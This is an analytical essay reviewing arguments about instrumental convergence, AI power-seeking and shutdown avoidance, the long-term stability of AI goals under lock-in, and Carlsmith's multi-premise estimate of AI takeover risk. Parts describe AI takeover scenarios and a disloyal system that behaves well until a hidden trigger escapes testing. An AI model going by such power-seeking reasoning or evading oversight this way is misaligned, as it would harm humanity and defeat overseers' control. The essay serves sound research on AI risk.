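Thorstad finds that showing a means is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, or pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The theorem about the two rooms does little to establish these further claims about power. It treats power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to help people, drink green tea or save the whales could seek this kind of power without harming anyone. To predict that it would take over a planet, we would need to know that its goals require that much power and that it has no strong objection to what a takeover would involve.

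Other philosophers have found similar gaps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with many aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts do not support it.

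Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. In each state, it does something harmless inside its own circuits, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the two rooms provide four more, the highest of 100 different rewards will be in Dreamland in 96% of relabellings. The reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown therefore implies that a patient agent will almost always go to Dreamland.

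That prediction implies that engineers could make an AI harmless by teaching it about Dreamland. If the prediction is wrong, it is probably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the 96 states and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but anyone who gives it has to accept that the number of states doesn't determine what an agent will choose.

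The Dreamland objection is especially serious for predictions about galaxies. If we count every arrangement of a galaxy's atoms as a different state, an active AI has an enormous number of futures to choose from, and shutdown looks like a very unlikely choice. If we count only the differences that matter to the AI, it may have just a few futures to choose from. We can't know which differences matter without knowing something about the AI's goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

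Even a correct count might be weak evidence about how a trained agent would behave. Thorstad gives the example of valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. Thorstad doesn't therefore have a 75% chance of committing a crime, because a person's upbringing makes some values much more likely than others. Training could do the same for an AI.

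Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They give every relabelling the same weight, but they acknowledge that some may be much more likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The objection is strongest for a system whose training we can study and weaker for an AI that nobody has built yet, because we know much less about how the unbuilt AI's goals will arise. But not knowing which goals are likely isn't evidence that they are all equally likely. If a forecaster gives them equal weight, the resulting probability depends on that choice as well as on the theorem.

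### Random desires without a drive for resources

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, but finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In Gallow's model, desires give a value to every possible history of the world. Each history has the same expected value, its actual value is equally likely to be above or below that by any given amount, and the values of different histories are independent. In a single decision, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Biases appear when there are more options, or when one choice leads to others.

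One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. When agents' values are drawn from a normal distribution, Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each history, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. Random agents differ more in how much they like options with higher scores, so these options are more often an agent's favourite and also more often its least favourite.

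Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping the same desires. An agent might have to choose between keeping its desires and then picking one of two prizes, or changing them so that it is certain to pick one particular prize. If the values are independent random draws, keeping its desires is better two times out of three, because the better of two draws is compared with a single draw. For the same reason, an agent tends to prefer options that give it more choices later.

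None of these biases amounts to a general drive to survive or gather resources. Gallow describes a game in which an agent can either take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to stay safe in the first round, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

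A good reply is that the models leave out the actions that matter most. Gathering resources or inventing a tool is useful because it improves everything the agent does later, and comparing two complete plans doesn't capture that. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, each leading to a different outcome, and 990 of them begin with making a certain tool. If the agent's preferences are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but there is a 99% chance that its favourite of all 1,000 begins with making the tool. To predict the agent's first step, we need to know how many of the best plans share it.

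This reply shows that Gallow's result about pairs of plans is compatible with strong convergence, but not that convergence will be strong in practice. Gallow notes that better technology may make the future less predictable, which would count against strong convergence, and the theorems don't settle which effect is larger. The tool example also assumes that the values of the 1,000 outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of real goals. An agent that likes a galaxy full of paperclips will probably also like one with slightly more. If the 990 extra outcomes are minor variations on the first ten, the tool adds little.

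### Power as a choice between lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general account of power. An agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 50% chance of one and a 50% chance of another. At any point in the tree, the agent can achieve some lotteries through its later choices but not others. The larger the set of lotteries it can achieve, the more power it has.

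Tarsney then considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution doesn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utility functions, and it gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. Convergence is weak if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolute if it does so with probability 1.

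Suppose a galaxy could end up full of gardens, computers or monuments, and an agent with no influence faces a one-third chance of each. A position with some influence would let it raise the probability of any outcome it likes to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent can do better there, so convergence is absolute. If the position instead let it raise only the probability of computers, agents that dislike computers would gain nothing, so convergence would be strict but not absolute.

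Tarsney gets different results from four ways of comparing the sets of lotteries:

| Why position X gives more power than position Y | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | Strict |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and lets the agent improve on each of them in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and some others | Weak |
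| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and lets the agent improve on each copy in every direction | Strict |

Survival fits this scheme fairly well. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Staying alive therefore gives it at least as much power, and usually more. Tarsney argues that the results also support convergence on seeking information and, less strongly, on seeking all-purpose resources such as money and energy. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close off others, so few can be compared this neatly.

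Knowing which position offers more options sometimes doesn't help predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose position Y gives gardens a probability of 1/2, computers 1/3 and monuments 1/6. Position X lets the agent choose between two lotteries, both of which also give monuments 1/6. One gives gardens 1/3 and computers 1/2, and the other gives gardens 1/6 and computers 2/3. An agent that prefers gardens to computers will choose Y, and an agent that prefers computers will choose X. A random agent is equally likely to choose either, because the extra lottery in X benefits only agents that would have chosen X anyway.

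Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that this limit is general. No complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can predict for every pair which position a random agent is at least as likely to choose. The proof compares two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. In Veto, the agent can rule out any one of the three outcomes, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. In Boost, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

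| Agent | Expected utility in Veto | Expected utility in Boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Veto |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Boost |

The assumptions about random agents don't determine which type is more common. Most agents will choose Veto if nearly all of them are easy to please, and Boost if nearly all are hard to please. Whichever position we rank higher, our prediction will be wrong for some distribution of goals that the assumptions allow.

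To predict how far an AI would expand in space, we would need to know how demanding its goal was. An AI that would be satisfied with almost any future might care mainly about preventing a few disasters, and could perhaps do that by defending a small territory. But an AI that wanted one rare arrangement of matter might value every extra bit of control.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

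Tarsney finds that convergence predicts much more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no option could be better than absolute power, whatever the agent's goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. If near-absolute power had no drawbacks, a hard-to-please agent would choose it over both Veto and Boost. An easy-to-please agent would choose it over Boost but would gain nothing by giving up Veto, which already gives it the highest possible expected utility.

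How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it already has. Suppose an agent expects a utility of b if it doesn't seek power, 0.99 if it tries and succeeds, and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try if 0.99q is greater than b, where q is its chance of success. If b is 0.01, q only has to be just over 1%, but if b is 0.9, q has to be about 91%. So even an agent that could gain near-absolute power might not try if it was already doing well.

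In a world of many powers, convergence may have relatively little predictive value. Tarsney compares such a world to human society, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in human society is often risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. If a world of many powers lasted, selection among competitors would probably be a better basis than convergence for predicting expansion.

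More than one agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each is willing to defer to the others, each has the power to decide the toppings. But agents that want different things and won't defer can't all have absolute power, so in practice near-absolute power over a galaxy would probably belong to a singleton or to a group that acts together.

Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. If this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no means would be absolutely convergent. Weak and strict convergence might still hold if we knew nothing about the agent's attitudes, because it would then be no more likely to dislike power than to like it. Those odds would change if designers managed to train an AI to dislike power.

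### Gaining control and using it

The theorems in these papers apply mainly to how an agent gains and keeps control. They give almost no help in predicting what it would do with that control, even though using it could take up nearly all of a trillion years. Both points are inferences that go beyond the papers' claims, since none of the papers extends its theorems to that timescale.

Tarsney assumes a distribution of goals that doesn't favour any outcome. This assumption makes it possible to predict that an agent will seek power, but it also makes every use of that power equally likely. If a random agent has gained absolute power over the galaxy and can choose gardens, computers or monuments, it has a one-third chance of choosing each.

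Gaining control could take only a small part of a trillion years. A probe traveling at half the speed of light would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in 200,000 years, or 0.00002% of that time. Even if expansion to other galaxies continued for 50 billion years, it would take only 5%. Predicting the agent's behavior for most of the remaining time would mean predicting what it did with its resources.

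Convergence would still be a partial guide after the expansion ended. An agent with more to achieve would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal and avoid wasting energy. We could reasonably expect it to guard its territory, but we couldn't tell from convergence alone whether that territory would contain gardens, monuments or something else. An agent that wanted only to finish one calculation might have no use for power afterward. Evidence about an agent's designers or training could make some uses of its territory much more likely than others, but we can't get that evidence from the theorems.

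### Assumptions that become harder to defend over a billion years

The theorems describe agents that choose the best available plan. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of arguments for this assumption that appeal to the risk of exploitation, as Omohundro's does. The assumption seems even more doubtful for an AI spread across a galaxy. Messages between its parts could take thousands of years, so the parts would have to make many decisions separately, and their combined behaviour might not fit any single utility function.

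Tarsney also assumes a finite number of outcomes and a decision tree that ends. Suppose an agent's resources grow by 1% for every century it leaves them unused. If there is a last century, the best plan is to wait until then and use everything. If there isn't, waiting a little longer is always better than using the resources now, but an agent that always waits achieves nothing, so there is no best plan for the theorem to describe. Physical limits probably rule out endless growth, so a finite tree may be a fair approximation. But even with one choice between two options each year, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible thousand-year plans, so an agent would have to use shortcuts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model doesn't show when an agent with limited reasoning would start to seek resources.

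The assumption of a fixed utility function may be the hardest to defend. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent if it still has the same goal when it uses that power, and 0 if its goal has changed. If the agent could get 0.5 by settling for less now, seeking power is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 51% chance of keeping its goal. A billion-year delay could affect that chance far more than a one-year delay, which might make little difference.

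## How long a pattern of behaviour would have to last

An agent that gathers resources to use in a billion years needs a good chance of still having the same goal by then, and anyone predicting how it will use them needs to know that chance. Forethought's essay on lock-in makes the most detailed case that the chance could be high. It describes how an institution run by AGI could copy its goals exactly, keep many backups, check the systems that act for it and defend itself against outsiders. Each measure lowers the chance that the institution's behaviour will change in a given year, but that yearly chance would have to be extraordinarily small for the behaviour to be likely to last a billion years.

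### Copying a goal without errors

Writing allowed people to influence later generations much more than speech had, but it preserves little detail. We can't learn from the Bible what its writers would have thought about a technology invented since. Forethought suggests that an institution with AGI could store whole minds instead. These might be software copies of human brains, or AI systems that had talked at length with the founders about their intentions. The institution could consult these minds about new cases.

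A computer can store such a mind as digits and protect it with error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and go by the majority. If faults occur independently, the chance that they change the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method protects calculations if several machines do each step and pass on the most common answer. Protecting a calculation of w steps this way takes a number of operations proportional to w log w, which is practical even for very long calculations.

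In a forum comment, Finnveden, the essay's lead author, worked through the example of keeping a petabyte of data, or about 8 million billion bits, for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory. He also assumed that once a day the computer resets all copies of each bit to the value most of them hold.

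| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | A given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million bits of the petabyte are wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Accidents could still destroy a whole computer, so Finnveden's scheme adds backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and lost data is replaced within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the data will survive the billion years. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for everything a civilisation computes but little for the minds of a few decision-makers.

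The last figure depends on the sites failing independently. On Finnveden's numbers, the chance of losing all five on the same day is about 4 in 10 trillion per year. Suppose a software fault shared by all five sites also has a one in a billion chance each year of wiping out the data. That is nearly 3,000 times as likely as five separate accidents, and it lowers the chance of keeping the data for a billion years from 99.96% to 37%. Adding a sixth site with the same software wouldn't reduce this risk. Forethought accepts that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, and concludes that a global catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy a well-distributed archive.

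### Checking the systems that act on the goal

Error correction keeps data unchanged, but an AI's goals could still change through correct processing of that data. Forethought points out that any AI working in the real world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that experience can shift, and an AGI's values might be similar. A goal such as preserving democracy also depends on how the AI understands democracy, which could change.

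Forethought's main remedy is to limit the power of systems that have learned a lot since their goals were last checked. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and treat any disagreement as a warning. Systems that needed long experience would work under less experienced supervisors. Before the institution adopted a successor, existing systems would examine its internal workings and test it in simulated crises, ideally without it knowing whether the crises were real.

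Some situations are very hard to simulate. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw the factors of a certain enormous number, if it could easily recognise those factors but the testers couldn't find them. Forethought suggests supervising the system closely whenever something so unusual appears, and using tools to read its thoughts, though it is uncertain how readable future AI systems will be.

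Fresh copies have a limitation too, because the more the world has changed, the more a copy has to learn before it can judge anything, and this learning could change its values. Forethought replies that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid troublesome arguments, stop doing philosophy, or even halt technological progress. Halting progress could help an institution last for millions of years, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and so would not survive for billions of years.

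### Outside disruption and confidence over different spans

The institution in Forethought's argument starts with uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI systems do all its essential work, so soldiers or workers can't bring it down by refusing to cooperate. These systems also watch everyone else closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Forethought's main doubt about this defence is cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage when power is highly centralised.

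Natural disasters would be less dangerous to such an institution than they are to people. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for several years. AI systems don't need crops, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

Forethought considers the arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption solid, but is less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the intended goals. Although it knows of no credible objection to total stability, it says it has no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift".

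Forethought's confidence also depends on the time span. It is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because the civilisation could do so without changing. Over billions or trillions of years, the civilisation would also have to master space travel, might meet aliens, and could face physical events that nobody has predicted. Forethought thinks aliens are the most likely of these to end a lock-in, but it excludes them when it gives better-than-even odds that a trillion-year society is possible.

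### The arithmetic of persistence

The hazard rate, k, is the chance that a state which has lasted so far will end in a given year. If k is constant, the chance of the state lasting t years is (1 − k)^t, which is very close to e^(−kt) when k is small. The expected duration is about 1/k years, though only 37% of such states last that long.

| Hazard rate per year | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years | Chance of lasting a trillion years |
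|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.005% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 37% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion years | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

For a pattern of behaviour to have an even chance of lasting t years, its hazard rate k must be about 0.69/t per year. For a billion years, that is about 7 in 10 billion per year. Forethought cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. That is about 1 in a million per year, which is about 1,400 times too high. An AI civilisation would therefore have to be at least 1,400 times safer from natural disasters than humanity is, even if nothing else could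 go wrong.

Small hazards from separate causes add up. If each year an institution has a 4 in 10 trillion chance of losing its archive and a 1 in 10 million chance of its goals drifting, its total hazard rate is almost exactly 1 in 10 million per year, so better storage would make practically no difference. Digital error correction is the best-understood part of Forethought's mechanism, but one of the other parts would probably limit how long an institution lasts.

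The hazard rate doesn't have to be constant. Forethought suggests that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to make itself more stable. Suppose it has a 95% chance of lasting ten years, and then a 95% chance of each tenfold increase in its age, from ten years to 100, from 100 to 1,000, and so on. Its chance of reaching a billion years is 0.95⁹, or 63%, and its chance of reaching a trillion is 54%. But its hazard rate would have to keep falling, to an average of about 6 in 100 billion per year between its 100-millionth and billionth years. New dangers, such as running short of energy, could make the rate rise instead.

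### What a test could establish

We don't have a good way to estimate k for an institution that doesn't exist yet. Reliability targets for telephone and computer networks are of little help, because they limit how much of the time a network is temporarily out of service, not the chance that it will stop for good. Engineers often design these networks to work 99.999% of the time, but that gives little reason to assume a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000. There are also no measurements to support a guess of 1 in a trillion, which someone might make because an advanced AI would be much better than people at preventing catastrophes.

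Suppose testers run AI systems for a total of N system-years and none of them fails. If the hazard rate is k, the chance of this is (1 − k)^N, which is about 5% when k is 3/N. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that k is no higher than about 3/N. A million copies running for ten years would give them 10 million system-years, and a bound of 3 in 10 million. But a system with that hazard rate would have only about a 1 in 10¹³⁰ chance of lasting a billion years. To bring the bound down to 7 in 10 billion, the testers would have to run the million copies for about 4,300 years without a failure.

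Even this assumes that the copies fail independently. If some flaw would make all of them fail at once, we learn no more about it from a million copies than from one. Ten years without a failure would then show only that the chance of this shared failure is below about 26% per year. The test would also miss problems that appear only after a system has been running for more than ten years.

Running the copies in fast simulations would help somewhat. At 1,000 times normal speed, the same experiment would give 10 billion simulated system-years and a bound of 3 in 10 billion, which looks low enough. But each copy would experience only 10,000 years, and only the kinds of events that the designers knew how to simulate. Measurements of goal drift in current models cover far less time.

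We can justify a very low hazard rate in ways other than counting failures. Finnveden's calculation for a petabyte over a billion years needed only a measured error rate and a simple model of how errors combine. A similar calculation for an AI's goals would need a well-tested theory of how goals change, which we don't have.

### When the hazard rate itself is uncertain

Forethought calls an institution stable if a very well-informed observer, who had seen how millions of similar civilisations turned out, would give it a high probability of lasting. Someone without this knowledge can be unsure whether the institution is stable. The chance that a state with a given hazard rate will last is therefore different from our credence that it has that hazard rate.

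Suppose a forecaster has 10% credence that k is near zero and 90% credence that it is 1 in a million. The state will almost certainly last a billion years in the first case and almost certainly won't in the second, so the overall chance is about 10%. If the forecaster instead put the weighted average of the two hazard rates, 9 in 10 million, into the formula, the answer would be practically zero.

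Learning more about the second case would hardly affect the forecast. Even if its hazard rate were 1 in 10 million, the state would have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. The forecast depends mostly on whether 10% is a reasonable credence in the first case, which is the hardest to test.

The average can also be misleading. If "near zero" means 1 in a trillion, the expected duration is about 100 billion years, but the state has an even chance of ending within about 800,000 years. The choice of figure could greatly change how valuable acting now seems.

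A less certain forecaster might think that k is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with each power of ten equally likely. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about 39%. If the lower limit were 1 in 10 billion instead, the chance would fall to about 16%, and there is almost no evidence for choosing one lower limit over the other.

Long enough observation could settle the question. In the example with two possible hazard rates, an observer who found the state still intact after ten million years could be over 99.9% sure that k was near zero. But people making the prediction today don't have that evidence yet.

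### When an agent would change its own goals

So far, the hazard rate has covered only changes the agent would want to prevent. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to keep their final goals, but he also describes four situations in which an agent might change them deliberately.

One reason an agent might change its goals is social signalling. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain by adopting one that makes it trustworthy. For example, it could make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others would be willing to trade with it. It might also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what they should be. Both reasons are most likely to apply where there are several powerful agents. A singleton has no rivals to reassure, though it might face the same pressures if it met an alien civilisation.

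The other two situations could arise even for an agent on its own. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Or it might drop part of a complicated goal to free the resources used to store and process it. Suppose keeping some rule uses one unit of resources a year, and the rule saves a million units whenever it applies. An agent that expects the rule to apply once every ten million years will do better without it. Over a billion years, the rule would apply about 100 times, and a forecaster who assumed the agent still had it would be wrong each time.

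A reader asked Finnveden whether even a singleton might accept some risk of drift in return for, say, ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden expected most to decline, because a singleton with modest aims would have enough resources to spare some for security, and one with unlimited aims would want to protect its claim on the resources of space. But Finnveden accepted that an agent might take the risk if it cared less about later times or didn't much mind the most likely kinds of drift.

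Bostrom adds that an agent may have to restate its goal when it changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. If it replaces its theory of physics with a better one, the old goal may translate into the new terms in several ways. The agent might then do something its designers would never have predicted, even while trying to preserve its goal.

Some institutions might also want their goals to change. Forethought suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist every influence except democratic voting or moral reflection. It could last a very long time, but we couldn't predict its later goals without predicting the votes or the reflection. It would regard these changes as improvements, so it would have no reason to lower this part of the hazard rate.

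Even an agent that never changes its final goal may change its behaviour. Bostrom notes that intelligent agents will routinely revise their instrumental goals as they learn. An AI might surround every star with solar collectors because it needs energy, then take them down once it finds a better source. If the chance of finding one were 1 in 10 million per year, the collectors would almost certainly be gone within a billion years. Anyone who predicts that an AI will fill space with one particular thing therefore needs to know whether it wants that thing for its own sake.

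An AI's outward behaviour could also remain similar through many changes of final goal, because of instrumental convergence. Predictions about expansion can therefore hold at a higher rate of goal drift than predictions about how the AI will use the space it occupies.

### Colonies that can't consult each other

An institution that only needed to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages take a few years to arrive. Forethought thinks that an institution spread across many galaxies could also be stable, even though its most distant parts couldn't communicate. Each colony would start with the same goals and keep them by the same methods. If two colonies met much later and had developed different ways of pursuing those goals, they could settle their differences by rules set before they separated.

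Distance is a bigger problem for interpreting a goal than for storing it. Each colony can keep its own backups, so it doesn't need to wait thousands of years for a replacement file. But Forethought also proposes that a central authority should interpret a complicated goal for everyone, partly because separate interpretations might lead to conflict. It acknowledges that the speed of light limits how far this can work, and initial rules might not cover every question that distant colonies have to settle alone.

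The number of colonies matters as well. Suppose there are a million, and each independently has a 1 in a trillion chance per year of abandoning the original goals. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1 in a million, so we would expect the first change after about a million years. After a billion years, about 1,000 colonies would have changed, but 99.9% would still have their original goals. It would therefore be very safe to predict that most of the colonies would keep their goals, but almost certainly wrong to predict that all of them would.

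This holds only if the colonies that change stay where they are. If even one began to take over its neighbours easily, its goals might eventually replace the original ones everywhere. The relevant hazard rate would then be much closer to 1 in a million than to 1 in a trillion.

### Competition and the limits of immortality

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons why rulers who wanted to preserve their societies forever have always failed. Rulers die, new generations replace old ones, governments can't monitor everything, and natural events intervene. Many modern governments also want to improve their societies rather than preserve them. Karnofsky thinks that advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these causes of change. In the extreme case, people living as software might inhabit a virtual world that automatically reset itself whenever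 some important feature changed.

Competition between societies is harder to remove. Karnofsky says an earlier critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made this point. Even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from outside, and would have to keep adapting to its rivals.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why this competition might end. The first society to develop AI that automates science could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress within months. The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Any of these seems possible, but an agreement would have to last for billions of years, and the advantage of defence depends on weapons that nobody has invented yet. Karnofsky calls the earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and is still far from confident in this one.

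In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep an agent's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that designers can keep an AGI's values separate from the rest of its thinking, or that a single AI will suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson estimates that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

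Some historical evidence supports the point about immortality. Forethought cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. But it also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the replacement of old leaders was by far the largest cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Removing death might therefore do more to preserve a regime's ideology than to keep a particular ruler in office.

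The comparison with software is less damaging to Forethought's mechanism than it seems. Old programs usually stop working because the machines and other programs around them have changed, even if the original file hasn't. An institution that controlled its whole environment could prevent many of these changes. Hanson's objection is strongest where an institution has to keep up with rivals, because it would need to keep changing its systems, and each change could cause its goals to drift.

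Finnveden agrees that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but still gives a non-trivial probability to one institution becoming dominant. Rival powers might also set up a stable compromise, or defence might be so strong that each power is stable and they interact in predictable ways. Finnveden believes this largely because these outcomes sound plausible and there are no great arguments for being confident in some alternative. That reasoning is enough to treat the outcomes as possible, but it gives us almost no information about k.

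If competition did continue, some important features of the future might still be predictable, even if no agent kept its original goals. Karnofsky notes that Hanson expects competition to fill the world with beings that work nearly all the time, because the population would grow until they had to work that much to survive. Karnofsky contrasts this future with lock-in and with a third possibility, in which society stays diverse and open to change, perhaps because people deliberately protect its freedom.

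Karnofsky also argues that an open society becomes more likely to end up locked in as time passes, much as Bostrom argues about unsettled conditions. Whether it stays locked in depends on the hazard rate after that. Suppose an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of becoming locked in, and each lock-in has a 1 in a million chance per year of ending. In the long run, society would be locked in 99.9% of the time. But it would go through about 1,000 lock-ins in a billion years, and we could infer very little about the goals of the last from the goals of the first.

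## How uncertainty multiplies along the chain of reasoning

Even an extremely low hazard rate would not be enough to make a cosmic prediction true. Someone would first have to build the AI, the AI would have to gain control, and its goals would have to give it a reason to expand. An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion depends on several steps all being true. A common objection to cosmic predictions is that they rest on highly conjunctive arguments, whose conclusions can be unlikely even when each step looks likely.

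Consider the prediction that one AI will spread through the galaxy and control it for a billion years. At least seven things would have to be true:

1. People build AI agents capable enough to run a civilisation.
2. One agent, or a group that acts together, gains lasting control.
3. Its goals persist while it prepares to expand.
4. Those goals favour expansion.
5. Expansion through space is feasible.
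6. No rival stops it.
7. The resulting pattern lasts for the whole billion years.

The probability of the conclusion is a product:

P(all seven) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(7 | 1 to 6)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability of a step if all the earlier steps are true. If every factor is 80%, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁷, or 21%. If every factor is 50%, the probability falls to 0.8%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, a forecaster would need each factor to be about 98.5%.

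The number of steps depends on the exact claim. Someone who predicts only what an AI would do once it had lasting control can leave out the first two, which raises the result from 21% to 33%. Predicting what the AI would build adds an eighth step to the original seven. If there were 100 equally likely uses for the galaxy, picking one of them would lower the result from 21% to 0.2%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

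*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known estimate of this kind, the probability that by 2070 AI systems would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

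| Premise, assuming that those above it are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
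| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about safe systems, partly because tests should reveal many problems before anyone deploys a system, and because companies would fear regulation and lawsuits. He also gave 40% to disempowerment, because it is a much larger harm than a trillion dollars in damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A world that had suffered that much damage might still bring the systems under control.

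Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed most important. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and a reader who now gives the first premise 95% and keeps the other numbers the same would get 7.5%.

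The Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* includes a condensed version from 2025, which Carlsmith also released as a recording, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*. As Thorstad restates it, the argument has the same six premises and date.

Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The argument ends when humans lose power, which is an early step in any prediction about billions of years. It also includes cases where many AI systems disempower humanity together and no single one ends up in charge. Even if we treat disempowerment as lasting control by one AI, five steps remain. If each has an 80% chance of happening, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% falls to 1.7%, and an estimate of 10% falls to about 3%. These figures cover only one way an AI could come to expand through space. People might also deliberately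 put an AI in charge, or a dangerous one might appear after 2070.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his account of how it happens. People don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so they treat optional events as necessary. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, which multiply to almost nothing if the list is long.

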